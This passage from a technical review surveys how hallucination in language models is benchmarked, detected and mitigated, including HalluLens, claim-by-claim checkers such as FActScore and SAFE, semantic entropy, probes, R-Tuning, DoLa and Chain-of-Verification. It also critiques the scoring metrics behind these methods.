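| HalluLens | April 2025; after Ji, Zhang and Huang | Yes, Ji, with changes | Yes | Yes |
| HalluPeer | 2026; after Ji, Zhang and Huang | No | No | No; it scores nine types of its own |

The developers' own benchmarks mostly fit this pattern. OpenAI built SimpleQA and Google built FACTS Grounding around the reference for checking an answer, and neither needed a survey's list of types. Meta's HalluLens is the exception, but it is weak evidence of a survey persuading outsiders, because Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung worked on both HalluLens and the original survey by Ji's team. It is better described as some of the survey's authors revising their own scheme.

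### The argument behind HalluLens

Bang and colleagues argue that Huang's and Zhang's teams conflate hallucination with factuality, because neither team's categories depend on whether an answer agrees with the model's training data. Their example is a question, asked in December 2024, about when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If a model's training data ends in September 2023, the answer "Tokyo, in 2021" is out of date but agrees with that data, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. An answer of Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, would be an extrinsic hallucination.

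The charge of conflation is only partly fair. Both schemes separate errors of fact from departures from the input, but neither distinguishes inventing a claim from accurately repeating an outdated one. To the user, Tokyo and Cape Town are both wrong answers, but the distinction matters to a developer because, as Bang and colleagues point out, teaching a model to abstain when it is uncertain can prevent inventions but adds no knowledge. A model with old data may need retrieval instead.

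A benchmark that judges answers against the training data can also miss false answers. Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. When GPT-3 was asked who really caused the 9/11 attacks, its answer was the US government. That claim appears often in web text, so the answer was probably not a hallucination by their standard. They accept this and treat the kind of error TruthfulQA tests as a problem of factuality. Someone who wants to keep conspiracy theories out of a chatbot therefore also needs a factuality benchmark.

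### How PreciseWikiQA works

PreciseWikiQA, the simplest of the three new tasks in HalluLens, asks 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. For each evaluation, software writes a new set:

1. It starts from 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages and sorts them into ten levels of difficulty, using links between pages to estimate how prominent each one is.
2. It picks 500 pages from each level and one section at random from each page.
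3. A language model writes a question that the section can answer, and then answers it from the section in a separate step.
4. The software discards questions without an answer in the section and answers of more than ten words.
5. The tested model answers without seeing the page. Llama 3.1 70B then judges whether it refused and, if not, whether its answer was correct, incorrect or unverifiable.

The test counts both incorrect and unverifiable answers as hallucinations. In a checked sample, 97.2% of the generated reference answers were right, and the judge was about 96% accurate on both of its tasks. Results varied by only about one percentage point between runs, even though the test's questions keep changing.

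The three measures are the refusal rate r among all questions, the hallucination rate h among attempted questions, and the share of all questions answered correctly, which equals (1 − r)(1 − h). The share of all questions answered wrongly is (1 − r)h. Bang and colleagues do not report that last figure, but it follows from the others. They tested 13 models from 2024, including these three:

| Model | Refused, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions (calculated) |
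|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.09% | 48.37% | 8.73% | 8.2% |

These models are too old for their results to be much of a guide to current ones, but the results show how much the choice of measure matters. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers and by far the most wrong ones. The smallest Llama was wrong on nearly half of the questions it attempted, yet gave the fewest wrong answers overall because it rarely attempted one.

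Bang and colleagues call every refusal here a "false refusal" because the answer was in the training data. That label is harsh, since refusing is better than guessing when a model can't recall a fact, and Calderon and colleagues found that a model may have stored a fact and still be unable to recall it when asked directly.

### The other tasks

LongWiki, the task with longer answers, includes questions such as what effects Cyclone Bejisa had on the island of Réunion. It splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported an average of 71% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers, the highest share among the 13 models.

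For NonExistentRefusal, the task about things that do not exist, the team made 8,000 false names by mixing up real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked each against a database. Language models also invented 1,950 businesses, events and products, and a web search confirmed that none existed. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed-up names as real, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1 405B.

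Part of this gap probably reflects how willing each model is to answer questions in general, since the same Llama model also refused more than half of the answerable questions in PreciseWikiQA. A refusal also does not always mean that the model recognised a false name. Google's Gemma models passed the medicine questions by declining to discuss any medicine, real or not.

HalluLens adopts existing benchmarks to test intrinsic hallucination. Vectara's leaderboard checks summaries of news articles, ANAH 2.0 supplies accurate reference documents, and FaithEval supplies documents that lack the answer, contradict each other or contradict common knowledge. The Vectara test had become easy for large models, many of which had hallucination rates below 5% in December 2024. FaithEval remained hard because models often reverted to common knowledge when a document contradicted it.

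The team did not generate new tests of this kind because a model acting as judge could misread the document. That worry is reasonable, but it also applies to LongWiki, where Llama 3.1 405B judges whether passages from Wikipedia support each claim.

### Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data

The definition of extrinsic hallucination depends on what a model's training data contains, which developers mostly keep private. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute for the full data, assuming that advanced models have trained on it. The assumption is very probably right, but it satisfies only part of the definition, because Wikipedia can show that the training data contained the correct answer but not that the data lacked the model's wrong one.

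A wrong date that a model learned from a fan site is not a hallucination under the definition, because part of the training data supports it, but PreciseWikiQA counts it as one because it differs from Wikipedia. In practice, the test measures agreement with an encyclopedia, much as a factuality benchmark does.

Bang and colleagues note that about 80% of SimpleQA's questions have Wikipedia as a source, that SimpleQA records refusals, and that it ranks models in a similar order to PreciseWikiQA. They conclude that SimpleQA, a factuality test, could serve as a proxy for an extrinsic hallucination benchmark. If so, the distinction between factuality and hallucination has changed how researchers interpret scores more than what they measure.

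NonExistentRefusal avoids most of this difficulty. No training data can describe a bookstore that researchers have just invented, so the model must have made up any details it gives. This is the only new task that measures what the definition describes without requiring researchers to guess what was in the model's training data.

### Errors in TruthfulQA

Bang and colleagues also examined TruthfulQA, which the surveys by Huang's and Zhang's teams list as a test of hallucination. They ran Llama 3.1 405B on the popular multiple-choice version, which takes the option with the highest probability as the model's choice. When they let the model answer in full, its answers to more than 200 of the items it had gotten wrong, about a quarter of the benchmark, could have been factually correct.

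Some of the problems come from the reference answers. According to one, recreational cannabis is illegal throughout Asia, but the question did not specify recreational use, and Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the benchmark came out. Other reference answers are true but too literal to be helpful. The reference answer to "What does 'WIKI' stand for?" is that it does not stand for anything, while Llama's answer was that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". In some items the supposedly correct option is a refusal such as "I have no comment", so a model loses the point if it chooses an actual answer.

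In the original validation, two outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, so the figure of a quarter does not mean that a quarter of them are wrong. Much of the rest probably comes from the multiple-choice scoring, where a model may assign a higher probability to a false option because its tone resembles the model's own style.

Bang and colleagues also call the benchmark saturated, because its questions have leaked into training data. That is hard to reconcile with a model that still lost a quarter of the marks on items it may have understood. The stronger complaint is that the score no longer measures truthfulness well, since a model can gain marks from having seen the questions and lose them for a sensible answer. Lin and colleagues originally had people read the models' written answers, which avoids the scoring problem but not the leaked questions or the faulty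 references.

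## Surveys of automatic detection and claim-by-claim checking

Most benchmarks come with reference answers or documents to check against, but someone reading a chatbot's reply often has neither. Researchers therefore also build detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a text contains a hallucination. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) reviews 105 automatic methods, and its latest version covers work from January 2020 to July 2025.

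### How the surveys sort detectors

Qi's team searched DBLP, an index of computer science papers, for records that combined "hallucination", "factuality" or "faithfulness" with a word such as "evaluation" or "benchmark". They kept 72 of the 223 records they found, after removing duplicates, papers on mitigation and papers on systems that handle images. They found another 147 papers through conference websites, Google Scholar and citations, and kept all of them, for a total of 219. Their PRISMA flow diagram therefore documents exclusions only for the DBLP search, which produced a third of the collection. They presumably rejected some papers from the other sources before counting the 147, but readers can't see which.

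Like Huang's team, they separate two standards, which they call source faithfulness and world factuality. Their main example, a news article that misprints the title of a Taylor Swift album, raises the same conflict as the misdated Ebola vaccine. They label each method by the standard it applies. All but one of the methods they list from before large language models check only faithfulness to a source, and checks against world facts became common only with chatbots.

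The survey groups detection methods into three families. Reference-based methods collect evidence and compare the text with it. Reference-free methods look for warning signs in the model's behaviour, such as inconsistent answers. LLM-based methods use a language model to judge the text. These families overlap because many reference-based methods now use a language model to make the comparison.

Other surveys divide the methods differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, by Huang and colleagues, separates methods for detecting factual errors into fact-checking and uncertainty estimation, which needs no outside evidence. Its fact-checking category includes "internal checking", which uses a model's stored knowledge instead of retrieved documents. Qi and colleagues warn that this can be circular, since one hallucination may confirm another. *Survey of Hallucination Detection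 Methods for Large Language Models*, by Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), first divides methods by whether the person checking can see inside the model. This is probably the most useful division for someone choosing a detector, because it rules out methods that they cannot run on a closed commercial model.

These surveys mostly list detectors without testing them on the same data. Li, Sun and colleagues compare strengths and weaknesses but give no scores. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews fact-checking and factuality evaluation together. It marks data availability as "not applicable", which suggests that it includes no new tests.

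Qi's team ran one test of four detectors on four summaries. The prompt from HaluEval accepted all four, including one that wrongly placed a robbery in Ballymena, a town the article did not mention. FacTool, which uses web searches, rejected the only summary that was both faithful and factual. Three of the detectors ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and four summaries are far too few to rank the detectors.

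### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on all of it is not very informative. Claim-level verification checks each statement separately. Suppose a model writes: "Alexander Graham Bell was one of history's greatest inventors. He was born in Edinburgh in 1847 and patented the telephone in 1876." A typical claim checker works through five steps:

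1. Split: a language model breaks the answer into short claims and replaces the pronouns, so one claim becomes "Alexander Graham Bell was born in Edinburgh".
2. Select: the model drops claims that no evidence could settle, such as the one about history's greatest inventors.
3. Retrieve: a search tool looks for passages relevant to each remaining claim.
4. Judge: a language model reads the passages and labels each claim supported or unsupported.
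5. Aggregate: the software combines the labels into a score.

FActScore, introduced in 2023, applies this approach to biographies and checks the claims against Wikipedia. It doesn't filter out claims that can't be verified, which matters less for biographies because they consist mostly of checkable facts. SAFE, from 2024, handles more topics. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, discards claims that are irrelevant to the question and runs several Google searches for each of the rest. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims because many answers also contain advice, opinions or hypothetical examples. The LongWiki task in HalluLens also checks answers claim by claim.

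FActScore measures precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. With S supported and N unsupported claims,

precision = S / (S + N).

A model can get a perfect score on this measure by making one safe claim and stopping. SAFE's designers therefore also reward answers for containing more supported claims, up to a chosen number K:

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K).

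If S is zero, F1 at K is zero. For an answer with 20 supported and 5 unsupported claims, and with K = 32, precision is 20/25 = 0.80, recall is 20/32 = 0.625, and F1 is about 0.70.

The term "recall" is loose here because the measure does not compare the answer with a list of facts that a good answer should contain, so an answer with 32 trivial but true claims gets full recall. F1 at K can also reward padding. If the model adds 12 supported and 11 unsupported claims to the answer above, precision falls to 0.67, but recall reaches 1 and F1 rises to 0.80, even though the number of unsupported claims increases from 5 to 16.

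The choice of K can reverse this result. With K = 20, the original answer scores 0.89 and the padded one still scores 0.80. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the models' answers for each type of text. This is sensible, but it makes the standard depend partly on how much the tested models write.

### Where each step fails

How a claim checker splits an answer affects how much each error counts. If the year in "Bell was born in Edinburgh in 1847" were wrong, a checker could count one unsupported claim, or one supported claim about the place and one unsupported claim about the year. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks affect detector scores, points out that systems with different rules for splitting and filtering claims divide by different totals. Their results are therefore not interchangeable, even if they use the same formula.

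Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove the error. "Edison improved the telephone before Bell patented it" is false, because Edison's transmitter came after Bell's patent. A careless splitter could turn it into "Edison improved the telephone" and "Bell patented the telephone", both true. Qi and colleagues similarly say that checking very small units can miss misleading implications and errors in the meaning of a whole sentence.

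The surveys' disagreement over unverifiable claims matters again in the selection step. If nobody could verify the 5 unsupported claims in the worked example, a filter that removed them would raise precision from 0.80 to 1.00. Zhang's team counts such claims as hallucinations, so by their definition the filter would delete every hallucination before scoring.

Retrieval can make a true claim look unsupported if the search misses the evidence, which is most likely for obscure subjects. Searching the whole web improves coverage but may turn up a page that repeats the model's mistake. A search can also return information about a different person with the same name, as with the two James Vincents in the 2023 factuality survey. Qi and colleagues add that searches are slow and expensive for a chatbot that has to reply immediately.

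The judge can misread good evidence. FActScore also has only two labels, so it marks a claim "unsupported" whether Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it, which merges Ji's intrinsic and extrinsic types. Belikova and Rykov describe a benchmark, FactCheckBench, that labels evidence as fully supporting a claim, partly supporting it, refuting it or being irrelevant.

Aggregation usually gives every claim the same weight. Qi and colleagues give the example of a medical summary that states a dose of 50 mg instead of 15 mg. If the summary's other 24 claims are correct, its precision is 0.96, even though the dose could seriously harm a patient.

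### Detection without outside evidence

SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, needs only the model's own answers. It assumes that these answers will agree on facts the model has learned but vary in details it has made up. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. SelfCheckGPT then compares each sentence of the main answer with the other answers. In one version, a second model estimates the probability that each of the other answers contradicts the sentence, and the average is the sentence's risk score.

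Qi and colleagues mark SelfCheckGPT as a test of faithfulness to a source. This is odd because the method doesn't require a source, and they also list it among the reference-free methods.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. "Dulce of Barcelona" and "His mother was Dulce of Barcelona" belong to the same group as answers to the question about Afonso II's mother, because each implies the other in that context. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

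H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

Suppose a model answers the question ten times, naming Dulce six times, Urraca three times and some other woman once. The semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Some versions weight the groups by the model's own probabilities instead of counting answers.

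A wrong answer can also score 0. If the model names Urraca all ten times, its entropy is the same as if it had named Dulce each time. Repeated sampling measures how much the model's answers vary, and a false association learned in training can make a model just as consistent as a true one. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all contain that error about 60% of the time. More samples would reveal some variation, but the entropy would still be low, at about 0.2 nats if the other 5% of answers agree with one another.

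Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) re-tested 22 detectors in *PARALLAX* and found an extreme case of this problem. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gets 0.5. A detector based on how much the model's internal activity varied over ten responses got 0.27 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to rate myths as safer than truths. They attribute this to the model being confident about the myths, so its activity varied little.

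Entropy-based detection can also wrongly flag correct answers as hallucinations. Ten different answers to "Name a French novelist" could all be correct, but they would have the highest possible entropy.

Probes are small classifiers used to detect hallucinations from a model's activations. To train one, researchers collect answers that people or software have labelled true or false, record the activations for each answer, and train the classifier to predict the label from them. SAPLMA, a 2023 probe, works this way. A probe doesn't need repeated answers to the same question, and it could catch an error the model makes consistently if the activations for that error differ from those for correct answers. They may not differ enough, since errors that draw on real associations can produce activations much like those of correct recall.

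Probes also require access to the model's internals and labelled examples of errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is equivalent to identifying a language from examples, which is known to be very hard. Reliable detection becomes possible when the detector also has labelled incorrect examples. The proof concerns an idealised detector that must eventually decide whether a model hallucinates at all, so it does not show how accurate a probe will be on a particular answer.

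### How the definition of a correct answer inflated results

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists scores of 0.93 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.79 for semantic entropy, and notes that both need 5 to 20 generations per question. These scores can't be used to rank the two methods, because the first is an AUC-PR and the second is an AUROC. AUC-PR depends on how common hallucinations are in the test data, so even a useless detector gets a high score if most of the text is false.

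A more basic problem is deciding which answers are hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested detectors whose developers had often relied on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. The usual rule treats an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, then combines the fractions of each text that this sequence makes up.

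Even in simple cases, this rule can mark a wrong answer as correct and a correct one as a hallucination. If the reference answer for Afonso II's mother is "Dulce of Barcelona", the wrong answer "Urraca of Castile" shares one word in three, "of", so it scores 0.33 and counts as correct. The correct answer "The mother of King Afonso II of Portugal was Dulce of Barcelona, who married his father, Sancho I, in 1174" contains the whole reference but has 20 words, so it scores 0.26 and counts as a hallucination.

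The researchers compared ROUGE with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acting as a judge. Three people labelled 200 answers, and each method caught about 96% of the errors they found. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The researchers chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on a random sample.

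They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels, using three question-answering datasets and two small open models. The table gives average AUROC for four of the detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and EigenScore and eRank are calculated from activations.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge's labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral 7B, judge's labels |
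|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

The best detector depended on the labels. With ROUGE labels, eRank was narrowly best for Llama and EigenScore was best for Mistral. Semantic entropy was best for both models with the judge's labels, so a developer who had relied on ROUGE could easily have picked the wrong method.

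The abstract reports a drop of up to 45.9%, which makes the effect sound somewhat larger than it was. The figure refers to perplexity on one dataset with Mistral, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a fall of 31% from the starting score, but the team divided by the lower score to get 45.9%. Some of the scores for Llama rose, as the table shows.

Answer length probably explains much of the inflation. ROUGE penalises long answers, so a detector that assigns higher risk to them will agree with ROUGE even if it cannot recognise false statements. The researchers found that simple rules based on length often matched or beat more complicated detectors, including semantic entropy.

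Hussain and Kantarcioglu found another source of inflated scores in how researchers build test data. In their setup for four of six datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A baseline that compared only the wording of the answers, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. One of their own probes reached 0.96, but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. HaluEval's original evaluation gave the tested model one answer at a time, so the problem lies at least partly in how others use the data.

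Some of the other results in *PARALLAX* are less reliable. The text reports that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but a table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

### Comparing detectors on the same data

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best comparison of detectors so far in 2026. It tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets, whose tasks include question answering, summarisation, mathematics, code and tool use. All the detectors scored the same responses from each of four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and some further tests used a 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses, and the study excluded abstentions.

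These are AUROC results for Llama 3.1 8B from five of the detectors:

| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | RAG | Summarisation | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Activations and labelled examples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Perplexity | Word probabilities from one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | Repeated answers | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
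| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers and their probabilities | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

A detector that uses activations had the highest average on question answering for all four models, but no family of detectors was best in every case. For example, another version of SelfCheckGPT did best on multilingual questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that use activations also varied in performance. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best averaged 0.75 over all the tasks and the worst averaged 0.57.

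The most surprising result in the table is that perplexity, which takes very little computation, did better than semantic entropy on all four tasks. *The Illusion of Progress* found the opposite for question answering, with the same Llama model and the same judge model. The two studies used different questions, and *OpenHalDet* used five samples per question instead of ten. Unlike *OpenHalDet*, the earlier study also counted abstentions as hallucinations. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so neither study settles which method is better.

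The test conditions in *OpenHalDet* favour trained probes. For each dataset, the team used 60% of the examples for training and 20% for testing, so a probe could learn from examples very similar to those in the test. Someone who installs a detector in a chatbot rarely has labelled answers to the questions that users will ask. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested one of their probes in a harder setting, on a dataset it had not been trained on. After training on the HaluBench dataset, the probe scored 0.80 on HaluBench but only 0.52 on RAGTruth.

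*OpenHalDet* also leaves out claim checkers such as FActScore and SAFE, so it can't show whether searching for evidence works better than examining the model. This is a large gap because claim checkers can find consistent errors that repeated sampling misses.

*SHAM-Bench* (2026) compares seven detectors that mark the exact words of a hallucination, including some trained on human annotations and some that only prompt a language model. Their scores are hard to interpret because people mark different words for the same error. Belikova and Rykov took passages that several people had annotated and scored each person's marks against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.29 when the marks had to match exactly and 0.65 when partial overlap counted. A detector that scored 0.65 on the second measure would therefore do about as well as a person.

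Belikova and Rykov propose a more lenient measure that gives full credit for any mark inside the annotated passage. Its weakness, which they tested, is that a detector can get a perfect score by marking a single character in each passage.

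## Reviews of mitigation techniques and how they weigh evidence

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make models produce fewer false claims, and several reviews collect them. The reviews explain how the methods work, but a developer would have trouble learning from these reviews how much any method helps or what drawbacks it has.

### How the reviews sort remedies

*A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models* (Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues, 2024) divides 32 techniques into prompt engineering and model development. These categories don't separate techniques that need training from those that don't. Prompt engineering includes the original RAG system, whose developers trained its parts together. Model development includes context-aware decoding, which needs no training, and TWEAK, which the survey classes as a kind of fine-tuning although it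 changes only how the model picks its words.

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues match each remedy to a cause in a model's data, training or use. This arrangement suits a developer who already knows the cause of a hallucination, but some remedies fit more than one cause. RARR, which looks for evidence and then revises a draft, appears both as a remedy for missing knowledge and as a way to keep a model's output consistent with its context.

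Zhang and colleagues sort remedies by the stage at which they apply: pre-training, fine-tuning on sample answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or use. This is probably the most practical arrangement, because someone who rents access to a finished model can skip to the last stage. Lamba and colleagues, writing in August 2026, also separate mitigation, which acts after pre-training, from prevention, which acts before or during it. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning from human feedback has features of both.

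Four methods illustrate how differently the reviews file the same remedy:

| Method | Tonmoy and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Prompt engineering | Data | Use: external knowledge |
| Training to abstain | Model development: fine-tuning | Training: little research | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Contrasting layers (DoLa) | Model development: decoding | Use: decoding | Use: decoding |
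| Checking a draft (Chain-of-Verification) | Prompt engineering: self-refinement | Use: decoding | Use: decoding |

### Retrieval and how it fails

A RAG system usually searches by meaning. Software splits documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. The model then uses those passages to write its answer.

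The original system weighed several documents against one another. If x is the question, y an answer and z a retrieved document, then

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over the K best-matching documents.

A document influences the answer more if the search rates it as more relevant. Many later systems simply paste the retrieved passages into the prompt.

Huang and colleagues devote a chapter to the failures of retrieval-augmented generation, which they divide into failures of retrieval and failures of generation. In one example of a retrieval failure, a user asks for the record for the fastest mile run on a track, and the search returns a page about a car, the Hennessey Venom GT. The model answers that the car holds the record, at 32 seconds. In another, a user asks which university the discoverer of penicillin attended. The search returns a passage about Alexander Fleming that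 doesn't mention his education, and the model answers that he went to Oxford.

Their third example seems to be in the wrong category. When asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, the model answers 95°C because the system retrieved a passage about high altitudes. But according to the passage, water boils at a lower temperature there than at sea level, which rules out the model's answer. The search was unnecessary, but the model also misread the passage. Either better searching or a model that abstained when its passages didn't contain the answer would have helped in all three cases.

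Generation can fail because models make poor use of evidence in the middle of a long input or because irrelevant passages distract them. The documents being searched can also contain errors. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which search software ranked text written by language models above text written by people, so a model can be given another model's hallucination as evidence.

### Training a model to abstain

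Fine-tuning on sample answers teaches a model that a question should get an answer. If the samples contain facts the model never learned in pre-training, it also learns to answer confidently without knowing. *R-Tuning* (2023) tries to undo this. The model answers each question in a set once, and software uses the known answers to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The developers add an expression of refusal to the examples it got wrong, then fine-tune the model on the whole set. The resulting model should decline questions similar to the ones it failed.

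The tested models had 3 to 13 billion parameters. The tuned models were much more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than other models were on all the questions. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because a model can raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. The untuned model also did well on the questions the tuned model chose, so much of the gain came from the choice of questions. Average precision is a fairer measure, because it is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The tuned models also scored higher on that measure, and their lead grew with model size.

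Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. After tuning, it answers 55 questions, 45 of them correctly, and declines the rest. Wrong answers fall from 50 to 10, and the hallucination rate among attempted questions falls from 50% to 18%, but the model also gives five fewer correct answers.

The sorting step is also crude. A model that fails once may have stored the fact but failed to recall it, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common in strong models. The tuning would then teach the model to give up on a fact it could have recalled with more effort. The model may also have guessed some of its correct answers.

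Zhang and colleagues object that abstention training generalises poorly to unfamiliar questions and that the sample refusals reflect what the annotators don't know. The second objection doesn't apply to *R-Tuning*, which tests the model itself. When a model uses retrieval, its documents may supply a fact it doesn't know. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore adapts the training so that the model declines only when it can't answer from its own knowledge and the retrieved documents combined.

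Zhang's team prefers to teach abstention through reinforcement learning, with a reward scheme that John Schulman suggested in 2023:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, stated plainly | +1 |
| Correct, hedged | +0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | −2 |
| Wrong, stated plainly | −4 |

If the model has a probability p of being right, a plain answer earns 5p − 4 on average and a hedged one earns 2.5p − 2, exactly half as much. Both are positive only when p is above 0.8. A model that maximised this reward would therefore answer plainly above 80% confidence, abstain below it, and never hedge. If developers want hedged answers, they need different numbers. (Changing how benchmarks score abstention would act on the same incentive.)

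Zhang and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make a model too cautious, but their example is weak. ChatGPT described a film called *The Only Thing* as a drama, then said in a later reply that it knew of no such film. They interpret the later reply as a refusal to give an answer the model already knew. But the first reply also included a plot about a young woman called Emily whose home town faces disaster, which looks invented, since the film is a silent romance from 1925. "Drama" may have been a lucky guess, in which case the later reply reflected the model's knowledge more accurately.

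### Contrasting layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) changes how a model picks each token, without retraining it or giving it documents. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one determines the next token. In the paper's example, the model must name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is fairly probable at every layer because it sounds right, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later layers. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises in this way.

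The input is the text so far and the model's internal numbers at each layer. Let q_j(x) be the probability of token x if the model had to answer from layer j, and let N be the last layer. For each token, the software:

1. calculates q_j for a group of earlier layers
2. picks the layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence
3. discards every token whose probability at the last layer is less than a tenth of the highest one
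4. scores the remaining tokens by F(x) = log [q_N(x) / q_M(x)]
5. turns the scores back into probabilities, from which the model picks its next token.

Because the score is the logarithm of a ratio, the new probabilities are proportional to the ratio itself. Suppose the last layer gives Seattle 0.5 and Olympia 0.4, while the earlier layer gave them 0.5 and 0.1. The ratios are 1 and 4, so if no other token passes step 3, Seattle gets a probability of 0.2 and Olympia 0.8. Step 3 is necessary because a nonsense token that rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would have a ratio of 100 and outrank both cities.

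DoLa adds only 1% to 8% to the time per token. It relies on later layers being more accurate than earlier ones, so if a model learned a falsehood in training and its later layers assign it a higher probability, DoLa can make the error more likely. It did not help the small GPT-2 model. It also made models somewhat more likely to repeat themselves, which the team countered with a repetition penalty. Users of closed commercial models generally can't apply DoLa because they have no access to the layers.

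### Checking a draft

Chain-of-Verification needs only a question and a model that follows instructions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes questions to check the draft, such as where Clinton was born.
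3. It answers them, placing Clinton's birth in Chicago and Bloomberg's in Boston.
4. It writes a new list that leaves both of them out.

The method works better when the prompt for the third step leaves out the model's draft, because the model otherwise tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. It also works better with open questions than with yes-or-no questions, because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

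The team tested the method on Llama 65B with 56 such questions. The share of listed names that were correct rose from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that a relatively small reduction, although it is more than a third. The questions had about 600 known correct answers, but the final lists averaged about one name, right or wrong, which is too few for a user who asked for "some politicians".

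The loss was much smaller on other tasks. In biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 55.9% to 71.4% while the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that supported claims barely changed in number, from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported claims fell by half. On questions with several short answers, the model made fewer errors and found more of the correct answers.

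The checks rely on the same memory as the draft, so they can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Detectors based on repeated answers have the same limitation. The model also has to generate several times as much text as it would for a direct answer, or more if it answers each checking question separately.

### What the reviews report

These four methods are also a convenient sample for testing the reviews. The table shows what each review reports about them in its discussion of mitigation.

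| Information | Tonmoy and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Lamba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | None | None | None | RAG only |
| Model tested | All four | None | Abstention only | None |
| Baseline | None | None | None | None |
| Cost | Checking a draft | Self-correction in general | Retrieval in general | RAG: "high" |
| Loss of helpfulness | None | Decoding in general | Abstention | None |
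| Independent replication | None | None | None | None |

The most important omission is effect size. The large table in Tonmoy and colleagues' survey has columns for metrics, models and datasets, but none for results. It lists precision as a metric for Chain-of-Verification, for example, but does not give the value. For 11 of the 32 techniques, including RAG and R-Tuning, the limitations column contains only "Details not provided".

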